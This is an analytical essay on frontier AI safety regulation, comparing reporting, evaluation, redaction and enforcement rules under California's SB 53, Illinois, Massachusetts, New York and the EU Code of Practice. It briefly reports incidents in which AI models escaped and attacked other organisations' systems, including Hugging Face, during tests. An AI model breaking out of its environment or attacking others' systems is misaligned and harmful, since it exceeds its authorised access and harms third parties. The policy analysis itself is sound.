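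Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" and has urged states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* puts Google and OpenAI on the opposite side from Anthropic. OpenAI prefers that states follow Illinois. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, said that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that tests the brake lights and windshield wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and reassembling it every few months.

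The comparison is fair about the amount of work, but it makes the Illinois audit look better than it is. A car inspector tests the car against government standards, while an Illinois auditor tests whether the company kept the promises in a framework it wrote itself. If the framework overlooks a danger, a developer can pass the audit while selling a model that poses it. Outside evaluators who form their own view have a better chance of noticing the danger.

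OpenAI also warns that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models, which could help defend against the harms that lawmakers fear. This would be a serious objection if developers had to wait for an evaluator's approval. As Ryan describes the proposal, however, evaluators would work to a calendar and the state could not stop development because of their findings. The evaluations could still slow a release indirectly by occupying the engineers who prepare it, to an extent that depends on how much access the evaluators need. They could also lead a company to postpone a launch until a critical report was out of the news, though the legislature presumably hoped that a damning report would have that effect.

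Under a fixed cycle, a developer can release and replace a model between reviews, a problem neither side has publicly addressed. Suppose evaluators finish a review on day 0, and the developer releases a new model on day 10 and replaces it on day 110. If the next review is due on day 120, no outside evaluator has to examine the model while it is the company's newest product. Shortening the cycle would help, but it would be expensive. A better rule would require an evaluation around each major release, plus periodic evaluations of models that remain in use or are never released outside the company.

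In late August, the provision still needed agreement from the House and Governor Maura Healey, who had left such safeguards out of her own economic development proposal. Missing the legislature's old July 31 cutoff did not necessarily end its chances. Healy (2026), in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, explains that new rules let lawmakers hold formal sessions after July for bills that House and Senate negotiators are still reconciling. At an Axios event with Anthropic's logo on the backdrop, Senator Barry Finegold, who steered the package through the Senate, argued that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards (Moberg, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*, October 2, 2026).

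### Arguments for more time

Developers argue that a tight deadline forces them to report before they have finished their work. This argument has some merit for incident reports. But a first incident report in California needs only the few facts that Illinois requires, plus whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A company should already know all of this by the time it concludes that an incident occurred. The argument is much weaker for release reports, because the developer sets the release date. The developer must already finish any test that its safety framework promises before release, and SB 53 requires no other tests, only a summary of the assessments the developer has made. Extra time would mainly help a company that wants to sell a model before knowing the test results.

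Another concern is that published details could help attackers. The coalition compared a detailed description of a company's defences to a bank posting its camera locations and guards' routines online. Chamber of Progress warned that attackers could exploit disclosed weaknesses, and that even explaining a redaction might reveal something useful. These are good reasons to omit details, and SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they are poor reasons to delay publication, because the details would be just as useful to an attacker later, unless they concern a flaw that the developer or its customers can fix in the meantime. Newsom's expert group recommended telling those who can fix a vulnerability before disclosing it widely, which would justify withholding the description of that flaw for a few weeks,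 but not the whole report.

OpenAI's complaint about fragmented regulation concerns duplicate filings. From 2027, for example, three states will each require a separate report of the same incident. Harmonisation would save developers work, but states could harmonise on a 72-hour deadline as easily as on a 15-day one. A company can satisfy differing state deadlines by meeting the shortest. Outside evaluations are harder to combine. If five states each required their own approved evaluators and methods, a developer would have to give five teams access to the same model. A state that wants frequent evaluations should therefore accept one done for another state to a similar standard.

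Trade groups also argue that the rules burden some companies but exempt their rivals. The coalition cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a developer outside the "large" category could build an influential and potentially risky model. Chamber of Progress feared that publishing detailed reports at release would erode developers' competitive edge and drive AI work out of California. A mandatory wait before release would make these concerns serious, because an exempt competitor could launch during it. A report due at release takes little time by comparison. A later deadline would still leave some developers of potentially risky models exempt. The coalition's suggestion to base coverage on a model's risk rather than the developer's size addresses this gap more directly.

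### Arguments for earlier and more frequent reports

The case for a short incident deadline depends on what the recipient can do with the information. When considering SB 53, the Assembly committee asked whether prompt reporting was needed for an effective response and whether the Attorney General was the right person to respond. It chose to send urgent cases to law enforcement within 24 hours and allow 15 days for the ordinary report. This is sensible if officials use the ordinary report mainly to learn from incidents, but 15 days is too slow if they are expected to warn other developers about a new kind of attack, because the same method may work elsewhere the next day. A shorter deadline brings more mistaken and incomplete reports, so the office receiving them needs enough staff to follow up.

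The committee's analysis also gave a reason to require reporting well before release, arguing that the most serious risks may emerge before deployment. The version of SB 53 then under discussion required developers to publish their assessments of risks from internal use. The enacted law instead requires them to send the state confidential summaries. The attack on Hugging Face supports the committee's concern, because one of the models involved was a prototype that would never have had a transparency report.

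OpenAI disclosed the attack without any legal duty to do so, which a developer could cite as an argument against a reporting duty. But Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it quiet. A reporting duty matters more when the victim has noticed nothing and only the developer knows what its model did. Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI. They deserve credit for their candour, but the public might have known very little if all three companies had stayed silent.

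Supporters of frequent evaluation can cite the developers' own findings. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that favours regulation, testified in Illinois that three leading companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told reporters that even the companies seem unable to reliably predict or control how their systems behave. If he is right, last year's test gives limited assurance about a model whose tools and users have since changed.

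The best reply is that there may be too few qualified evaluators. In 2025, the Assembly committee thought that auditors needed until 2030 to prepare for one compliance check a year. Massachusetts wants a harder review three times a year. The field may have grown since then, but if evaluators are still scarce, developers will compete for the same few teams and the reviews may become superficial. A legislature could start with one thorough evaluation a year and increase the frequency as more evaluators become available.

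### Claims about motive

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. The drafts are consistent with this on the contents of the release report and the definition of an incident, where the final text moved towards the coalition's position. They are less consistent with it on timing, since the coalition asked for a cure period twice as long as the committee's and got none, and both reporting deadlines survived. The drafts also cannot show whether legislators gave way to pressure or found some of the objections persuasive.

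Anthropic's support for stricter rules has also attracted suspicion. The company has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block some releases. Mother Jones describes the bill as an effort to concentrate regulatory power in a single agency and warns that it could displace stronger state laws. This is close to a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal counts against the charge to some extent, because Anthropic would itself be evaluated and the findings would be public. But supporting the proposal commits the company to little if a federal law later overrides it. A better test of its motives would be whether it would accept a federal law that kept outside evaluations every four months.

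In the same week of August, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor their own models more closely and opposed a Massachusetts rule that would have outsiders examine them. These positions seem less contradictory if the company prefers to supervise its own models, or if it sincerely believes that its engineers understand them better than any outside evaluator could. Its public statements are consistent with either explanation.

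## Letting a release go ahead while the duty is met

A developer with an unfinished report on launch day must postpone the launch or break the law, unless the law provides another option. The EU Code of Practice and the state laws provide several. Most delay or shorten the paperwork, which leaves outsiders with less information for a time. Letting a developer delay the safety tests themselves is far riskier, because customers would then be using a model whose dangers nobody has measured.

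### Publishing on the day of release

The state laws let a developer publish its report at the moment of release, so an error or an evasive passage may be discovered only after customers have the model.

A developer could abuse this by publishing a thin report on release day and filling the gaps weeks later, so that the version an investigator eventually reads looks complete. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep or date earlier versions. An enforcer can easily deal with this by saving a copy of each report on release day and judging compliance by that copy.

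Under the EU Code, officials should receive a signatory's safety framework before the model is released. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the part of the Code that covers the most capable models, a signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, then give it to the AI Office within five business days. The Office should therefore have the framework about a week before release, and can check the Model Report against commitments it has already seen.

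### An interim report

Under the Code, the AI Office must have access to the full Model Report by the time the signatory places the model on the EU market. Signatories file it through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If the full report isn't ready, the signatory may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. For a model released on Monday, March 1, 2027, the extended deadline would be Monday, March 22.

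The interim report consists mainly of the company's reasons for going ahead. It must contain:

- a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- anything about the model that materially changes the risk landscape, such as a much more efficient way of training or reasoning that humans find harder to read

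The full report adds most of the evidence. It includes all relevant test results, how the company ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. It also describes the safeguards and their limitations, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. For up to three weeks before it arrives, the AI Office knows what the company concluded but has little means of checking it. The delay affects the public less, because the Model Report is normally confidential and the Code sets no date for publishing a summary.

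The AI Office's loss from a delay also depends on how soon its staff would have read the full report. The experts who chaired the drafting of this part of the Code recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. If the unit is too busy to open a report within three weeks of receiving it, the Office loses almost nothing from the delay.

The delay applies only to the report. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, and may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. A company that has finished testing but is still checking tables and writing up methods can use the delay. If a company hasn't run an important test, it can't honestly write the justification that the interim report requires.

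A company could abuse the delay by using it for every release. If it released a new model every 30 business days and delayed every report by 15, the AI Office would lack a full report on the company's newest model half the time. The Code doesn't limit how often a signatory can use the delay, but the good-faith condition allows the Office to refuse a company that always uses it. The Code doesn't define good faith or describe how to apply for the delay, so a careful company would ask the Office before launch. Otherwise, it may learn afterwards that its report was late from the first day.

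A developer could also abuse the arrangement by releasing a model on a guess and finding the evidence later. The AI Office can check for this by comparing the reasons given in the two reports. If the full report justifies the release on grounds that were not in the interim report, the developer may not have finished its assessment in time. An American legislature that copied the arrangement should require the developer to explain any such change.

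Companies can also use the 15-day delay for updates to a Model Report. With the usual five business days added, the AI Office might not receive an update until 20 business days after the company approved it. This matters most after a serious incident, when officials need the revised risk assessment quickly. None of the three American states has an interim transparency report.

### Reusing the work on an earlier model

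Developers often release several models at once, or a cheaper version of a model they have already assessed. The Code requires less work for a "similarly safe or safer model". *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the large, medium and small versions of Anthropic's Claude. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, most of its work will be on Opus.

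The developer first chooses a safe reference model. That model must have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The developer must also know the model well, which the Code assumes if the model is its own, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. As the Code is worded, an interim report probably isn't enough, so a developer that delays the Model Report on its largest model may have to wait before using that model as a reference.

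It then compares the new model with the reference model, one risk at a time. For each risk, the new model must meet three tests:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
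- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe that the risk has grown.

A model can pass the comparison for biological risk and fail it for cyber risk, for example if extra training made it better at breaking into computers but taught it no biology. The developer must allow a margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in the new model's Model Report, so it still has to file one. The report can refer to information the developer has already given the AI Office, and it can cover several models if readers could not understand the assessment of one without the others.

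If the models are similar on a given risk, the developer doesn't need an outside evaluation of that risk before release, or have to give independent evaluators free access to study it afterwards. If the new model is similar on every identified risk, the developer doesn't have to provide the six-monthly updates either. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model, so the public may see nothing about the new model's risk assessment.

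The benchmark test is weakest when scores approach the maximum. If the reference model answers 98% of the questions correctly, a far more capable model can gain at most two percentage points, which may look like measurement error. A developer could exploit this by choosing an old, easy benchmark. The Code requires benchmarks to be at least state of the art, and the AI Office should reject a comparison in which both models score near the top.

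Small gains can also add up. If five successive models each score 2% higher than the one before, and the developer dismisses each gain as minor, the fifth will score about 10% higher than the original. Developers can avoid this by comparing every new model with the last one that received a full assessment. The Code seems to require this, since a reference model must have completed the full process, but it doesn't expressly forbid using a model that itself qualified by comparison as the reference.

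The Code also accepts as a reference any model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, even if the developer never assessed it to the Code's standard. Without this concession, no model could have served as a reference at first. It should become less useful to developers as new models outperform the old ones. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time if the model lost its status because of a newly discovered danger, although the developer would then have to update its Model Report anyway.

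California has no comparable rule. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, but the report only has to summarise the assessments the developer made under its own framework. If that framework lets the developer rely on tests of an earlier model, the report can summarise those. The developer therefore sets the standard for how similar the two models must be.

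### Redacting the public version

SB 53 allows a developer to redact a published document only when necessary for a purpose the act lists, such as protecting trade secrets or complying with another law. The developer must state in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those purposes allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

A useful redaction note might read: "We removed two paragraphs on how our filters recognise requests about dangerous pathogens, because an attacker could use them to avoid detection." Readers then know what the missing text was about and can judge the reason for removing it. Readers learn almost nothing from "We removed confidential information", and an enforcer should treat that note as a failure to describe the redaction.

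The developer doesn't have to file the unredacted version with the state, so when the report comes out, the Attorney General sees only what the public sees. A company could label an embarrassing test result a trade secret, and officials might never learn enough to object. The five-year rule preserves the evidence, but officials would already need a reason to ask for it.

New York's original act went further by requiring large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and the Attorney General, as Davis Wright Tremaine described it in December 2025. The March 2026 amendment replaced that text with language closely following California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In Illinois, developers must post a redacted version of the yearly audit report and submit it to the state, the National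 Law Review reports.

Under the EU Code, the AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws require them, and the AI Act obliges the Office to protect confidential information. A signatory has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary can omit sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the signatory's safeguards. EU officials therefore learn much more than officials in California do, but the public may learn less than it does there.

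The better rule would combine California's public report with the Code's unredacted filing. Companies may reasonably worry that a state office could leak their secrets or lose them to hackers. The state could protect unredacted transparency reports by restricting access to them, as SB 53 already requires the Office of Emergency Services to do with its confidential summaries on the internal use of AI models.

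Redaction rules have a further weakness in California because the transparency report is a summary. A developer that writes "we tested the model for biological risks and found them acceptable" has nothing to redact and no omission to explain, so an enforcer who looks only for improper redactions will miss the problem. The enforcer would have a stronger argument that the act requires a summary of the assessment and its results, and that this sentence doesn't really give one.

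### One filing for several laws

The simplest way to avoid duplicate work is to write one document that satisfies several laws. A developer whose system card serves as its California report can add to it whatever else New York or Illinois requires. The EU Code allows a signatory to deliver its Model Report through a public link. In theory, one public document could satisfy all four laws, but few companies would publish an unredacted account of how they protect their model weights.

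A state can also accept compliance with another government's rules. California allows this for incident reports, in the following steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
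2. The developer declares to the office that it intends to comply by following the federal rule.
3. As far as the developer meets the federal rule, California treats it as having met the state's incident-reporting duties.
4. If the federal rule no longer meets the conditions, the office must revoke the designation.

The federal rule does not have to require any report to California, so the state could lose direct notice of incidents. The state could prevent this by requiring, as part of the arrangement, that the developer send a copy of its report to the Office of Emergency Services, which would add very little work.

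A developer could leave the state system and then ignore the federal one, putting the public at risk. SB 53 guards against this by treating a breach of the designated federal rule as a breach of California's act. This applies even to federal guidance, so a document that is voluntary under federal law could become binding under California law on a developer that chose to rely on it. The arrangement doesn't cover transparency reports, which are still due under California's own rule.

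Illinois accepts a wider range of federal rules. Morrison Foerster explains that the state's emergency agency, after consulting the Attorney General, must designate equivalent or stricter federal rules on incident reports, catastrophic risk reduction and independent audits. The developer again declares its intent to follow the federal rule and counts as compliant to the extent that it meets that rule. The wider scope saves more work, but a mistaken designation would also do more damage, because a weak federal audit could replace the only outside check that Illinois requires. An incident report in the wrong format would still reach an official.

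The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, shows how such a rule can go wrong. It would treat a developer as having met its publication duties if the developer "agrees to be bound by" the EU's safety and security requirements and has produced a broadly similar safety protocol. But a developer could agree to the requirements without following them, and the European Commission allows signatories to withdraw from the Code at any time. California's wording is safer because it protects a developer only to the extent that the developer complies.

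### Cure periods and safe harbours

The 60-day cure period that trade groups requested in California would have let a developer release a model and start writing its report only after a notice arrived. A legislature that wants a cure period should limit it to clerical mistakes and allow it only once per model. It could also count the days from release instead of from the notice, so that a developer gains no extra time if officials are slow to notice the breach. SB 53 has no cure period, but its penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a developer that quickly corrects an honest mistake could receive a smaller one. In Illinois, according to the National Law Review, the state can charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement or for false information that the developer hasn't corrected.

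A safe harbour protects a developer that has followed a stated procedure, even if someone later finds fault with the result. Under SB 53's narrow safe harbour, a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk doesn't break the act if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. If a company relies on careful tests to report that its model can't help build a weapon, and researchers later find a way to make it do so, the company has a good defence. It would have a poor one if its own staff had warned that the tests were too easy, because the statement must be reasonable as well as sincere.

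This protection applies only to what the developer stated. It doesn't cover a company that publishes no report because it honestly mistook a commercial preview for a test, although the company's honesty may reduce the penalty. Without this limit, almost any developer that reported late could claim to have misunderstood the law.

The Cunningham bill offers a much larger safe harbour. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms caused by its model unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. This would give companies a strong reason to publish, but victims would lose the chance to recover damages for ordinary carelessness. A careless developer could get that protection with a report that nobody had checked. A legislature that accepts this trade-off should at least require that the report be complete and accurate and that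 the developer have followed the protocol.

Signing the EU Code gives weaker protection. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that providers can use the Code to show compliance with the AI Act. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code. Other providers must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and model access. Signing therefore makes compliance easier to prove, but it doesn't protect a provider that ignores the Code.

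### The EU's first year without fines

The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. During that year, providers were legally required to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the AI Office could neither fine them nor compel them to hand over information, so it relied on cooperation. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the Office helped providers implement the rules, received information from them and held "technical compliance dialogues", which are discussions of whether providers' practices meet the Act.

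The European Commission also promised leniency to signatories that did not fully implement all of the Code's commitments immediately. It had published the Code on July 10, 2025, only 23 days before the duties began, and some of the cybersecurity measures take much longer than that to put in place. In its Q&A on the final Code, the Commission wrote that the AI Office would not consider these signatories to have broken the Code and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Office would assume good faith and work with them towards full compliance. But in its answers on how to sign the Code, the Commission wrote only that the Office would "not necessarily" consider the commitments broken.

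The weaker wording let the AI Office object if a company made no effort. A company that relied on the stronger wording could reasonably have expected more protection. The difference had little practical effect while the Office could not fine anyone, but it shows why an authority should put such a promise in a single text.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta isn't on the list. The promise didn't cover companies that hadn't signed the Code, although they couldn't be fined during that year either.

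The arrangement's drawback was that a late or poor report had no legal consequence for a year. A company could have signed for the lenient treatment, postponed the expensive work and withdrawn when enforcement began. The benefit of doing so was limited because the AI Act's duties applied throughout and continue to apply after a withdrawal, and because the lenient period had a fixed end. A provider whose model was still on the market without a proper risk assessment on August 2, 2026, could no longer rely on the promise of leniency.

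Providers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, into compliance. The Commission's guidelines treat later versions from the same large pre-training run as the same model, so a provider might argue that a much improved version released in 2026 also has until 2027. The AI Office should resist this argument where the improvement creates new risks, because otherwise providers could use an earlier model's release date to delay compliance for a new product. Providers that signed the Code have a weaker case, because it requires a new assessment before they offer a deliberate change that undermines the previous assessment.

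Enforcement did not change abruptly when the first year ended. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes compliance dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and expects them to continue and perhaps intensify, with formal powers available where dialogue is not enough. This is sensible for disputes about method. But if every late report leads only to more dialogue, companies will learn that the deadline is still not enforced. The Office could avoid this by setting, at the start of each dialogue, a date after which it will use its formal powers.

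Imposing duties for a year without fines still has an advantage over postponing them, as Illinois has done with its audits. European providers had to begin the work, and officials could learn from real filings before either side faced litigation. This approach suits a new law whose requirements are hard to interpret. It is harder to justify for simple duties such as publishing a document on a website, and California allowed developers only three months between the signing of SB 53 and the first possible penalties.

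### A launch with the biological tests unfinished

Suppose a large frontier developer that has signed the EU Code plans to release a new model on March 1, 2027. It has finished its cyber evaluations and found the risks acceptable, but its biological evaluations are only half done. The marketing is ready and customers are waiting.

The company can't lawfully place the model on the EU market that day because of its duties under the AI Act, which it has chosen to meet through the Code. Every signatory must assess the risk that a model could help someone carry out a biological attack, and must find both that risk and the overall risk acceptable before release. The 15-day delay doesn't help, because the company would have to justify in its interim report a conclusion it hasn't reached. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so an evaluation that had just begun would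 probably postpone the launch by about a month.

The company could avoid a late filing by releasing the model in the United States and holding it back in Europe, because the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the EU market. But a launch abroad could still breach the Code. As a signatory, the company has also promised to proceed with a model's development and *use* only if its risks are acceptable, and the Code defines use to include use by others. However, the AI Office might find it hard to act against a model that nobody in Europe could buy.

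Under SB 53, whether a company can release a model before finishing its biological tests depends on the company's own safety framework, because the act requires no particular biological test. If the company promised in its framework to complete biological evaluations before deployment, releasing the model without them would break the act, even if the transparency report disclosed the gap. If it made no such promise, it can release the model and publish a report summarising the assessments it has made. The report should state plainly that the biological tests are unfinished. A claim that the company had "assessed the model for catastrophic risk" could mislead readers into thinking the assessment was complete, and the company could hardly call that claim reasonable when it knew tests were still outstanding.

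SB 53 doesn't clearly require the company to add the biological results to the report when they arrive two weeks later. Unless the company has promised an update in its framework or releases a substantially modified version, the public might never see them. California could fix this by requiring a developer that releases a model during an assessment to name the missing tests and publish their results by a fixed date. Customers would still be using the model before the results were known.

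The outcome changes if the company has done more of the work:

| Position on launch day | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| All tests finished, but the report is not | Release allowed with an interim report if the AI Office accepts the company's good faith; full report within 15 business days | No release until the transparency report is ready |
| The company's own biological tests finished, but the outside evaluator's are not | No release, unless the model is similarly safe for biological risk or an early search found no qualified evaluator | Release allowed unless the framework requires the outside test first; the report must describe how far outsiders were involved |
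| Model similar to a fully assessed one for biological risk, with the required benchmarks run | No outside biological evaluation needed; the company must still complete its own assessment, which can reuse earlier work that remains valid | No special rule; the framework determines what testing is needed |

A company that has finished its tests but not its report can launch a model in the EU but not in California. If it has finished the report but not the tests, it may be able to launch in California but not in the EU. The EU's priority, testing, is the better one because three weeks without a full report is less dangerous than three weeks of public access to a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

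## Checking whether a report is missing, late or false

A developer can fail to publish a report, publish it late, or publish one that is false or incomplete. Anyone can see that a developer has released a model without posting a transparency report, but outsiders have almost no way to notice if the developer leaves its worst test result out of the summary.

| Failure | Evidence that reveals it | What can stay hidden |
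|---|---|---|
| No report | The model is available and the developer's website has no report | Whether the model is above the computing threshold, or a new version is substantially modified |
| Late report | Dated copies of the website, compared with the date of first access | A private preview before the public launch |
| Incomplete report | Comparison with the statute's list and the developer's safety framework | Tests that the developer ran and never mentioned |
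| False report | Internal records, employees, audits, new tests of the model | What the staff knew when they wrote the report |

A missing report is easy to spot only if the law requires the developer to publish it. Developers send incident reports and periodic risk summaries to state offices in confidence, so journalists and rival companies can't tell whether they have been filed. The office may not know that an incident report is missing either, because it also receives nothing when a developer has had no incident.

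The Illinois act lets members of the public report incidents through the same channel as developers, so a company could alert the state if a model broke into its systems. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, which works poorly when a developer has kept quiet about an incident.

### What outsiders can find

A watchdog group can use the developer's safety framework to list each step the company promised to take before release, then look for each one in the transparency report. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, based its allegations against OpenAI on this kind of comparison.

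Suppose a company promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for hacking ability, but its report on the latest model mentions only internal tests. The company either skipped the outside test, which would breach the framework, or ran it and left it out of the report, which would breach the duty to describe outside evaluators' involvement. The watchdog has a good complaint under SB 53 without knowing which happened. If the company promised outside testing only "where appropriate", the watchdog has very little basis for a complaint.

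To show that a report was late, an outsider needs to know when it was published and when a third party could first use the model. Public web archives often record the publication date. The date of first access is easy to find for a public launch but much harder to find for a private preview, especially if the customers have signed confidentiality agreements.

Researchers can also test a released model themselves. If a company reports that its filters reliably block instructions for making nerve agents, and a researcher obtains such instructions in an afternoon, the company should explain the discrepancy. But the researcher may have used a later version of the model, or a trick nobody knew about at release. And outsiders normally reach the model only through its filters, so they can't check what it could do without the filters.

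### How complete developers' documents have been

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they publish, using 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the drop doesn't mean that each company disclosed less. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney both scored 14. Training computation, which determines whether the state laws cover a model, was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

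*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined 30 AI agents, which are products that use a model to carry out tasks with limited supervision. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the index found no information on outside testing for 23. Some of these developers build on another company's model, and the state laws would not require a transparency report from them, so the figures are better evidence of the industry's disclosure habits than of compliance.

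The study closest to a watchdog's comparison is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang and colleagues (2025). They compared the public conduct of 16 companies with their safety commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company could score zero because it protected its weights badly or because it published nothing about protecting them, and outsiders can't tell which.

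These studies mostly describe documents that companies published voluntarily, so they provide a baseline for judging the new laws. To measure compliance, a new study would have to list every frontier model released in California since January 2026 and check each report against SB 53. It would cost little, and California's Department of Technology could commission it for its yearly review of the act. The study would show which required items were missing, but not whether the reported information was true.

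### Employees who report violations

An employee may know that the company left a test out of its report, or that managers rewrote a finding. Illinois protects employees who disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. They can go to the state emergency agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but the list doesn't include journalists or watchdog groups. The developer may not retaliate against these employees, or use a contract or policy to stop them from disclosing.

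Large frontier developers in Illinois must also provide an anonymous internal channel for employees' disclosures. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. An internal channel is useful for correcting an honest mistake before release, but less so when senior managers chose to mislead the public, because they may learn of the complaint before the state does.

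These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) added similarly limited protections to California's Labor Code. But the best witness to a late report may be a salesperson who knows that customers in a supposed test were using the model for their own business. In Illinois, that salesperson would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. A legislature drafting a new law should protect any employee who reports a violation, whatever their job.

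Illinois also seems to have made a drafting error. The enrolled text exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from the state's freedom of information law, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court might well correct the mistake, and other exemptions could apply, but an employee deciding whether to report shouldn't have to depend on either.

In Europe, people who work with AI providers can securely report possible violations through the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. These companies may be good sources because they use the model heavily and receive technical documents that the public never sees.

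Employees who complain to an enforcer can be mistaken, and someone on a five-person safety team may be easy to identify even if the complaint is anonymous. The enforcer should therefore use a complaint mainly to decide which records to request. If the records prove the violation, the employee may never have to testify.

### Demanding documents from the company

California's Attorney General can subpoena records under the state's general investigation law, and California has subpoenaed OpenAI. In the European Union, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to hand over its compliance documents and any other information needed to assess compliance. Under the same article, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making the request.

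Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. It must also warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can therefore penalise a false answer without proving that the original Model Report was false.

The Commission sent its first information requests in late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, which must be too late because Borak's report came out three days earlier.

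One set of requests covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered how companies comply with copyright rules and what data they used for training. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that the safety requests went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the copyright requests to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests, but that is probably the total for both sets.

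The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen later named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. The Commission sent the requests after AI models attacked other organisations' systems during tests.

The copyright requests show how an authority can follow up on a missing document. Officials could see that the recipients had not published the required summaries of their training data, and already knew that they had not joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. The safety requests are harder to follow up, because the AI Office must judge whether the answers are true. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent companies guidance on carrying out an outside evaluation, which should make their answers easier to compare.

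The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the EU's requests as a step before a possible formal investigation. The requests don't show that any recipient has broken the law.

#### What to ask for

A request for records works best when it covers those made before the investigation began. Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored below 50% on a test of help with biological weapons, the threshold set by the company's own framework. An enforcer could ask for the test logs, every draft of the report and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. If a log from two days before release shows a score of 62%, the report was false. If an early draft gave the true score and a manager deleted it, the company will struggle to claim good faith.

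Records are less helpful if the developer avoided creating them. A developer that never ran a test has no bad result to hand over, and managers may discuss awkward findings by phone. If the developer promised the test in its framework, the missing log is evidence of a breach. If it didn't, the enforcer may need an employee to explain what happened.

### Testing the model

The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself. *Article 92* allows it to do so to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or other technical means, including source code.

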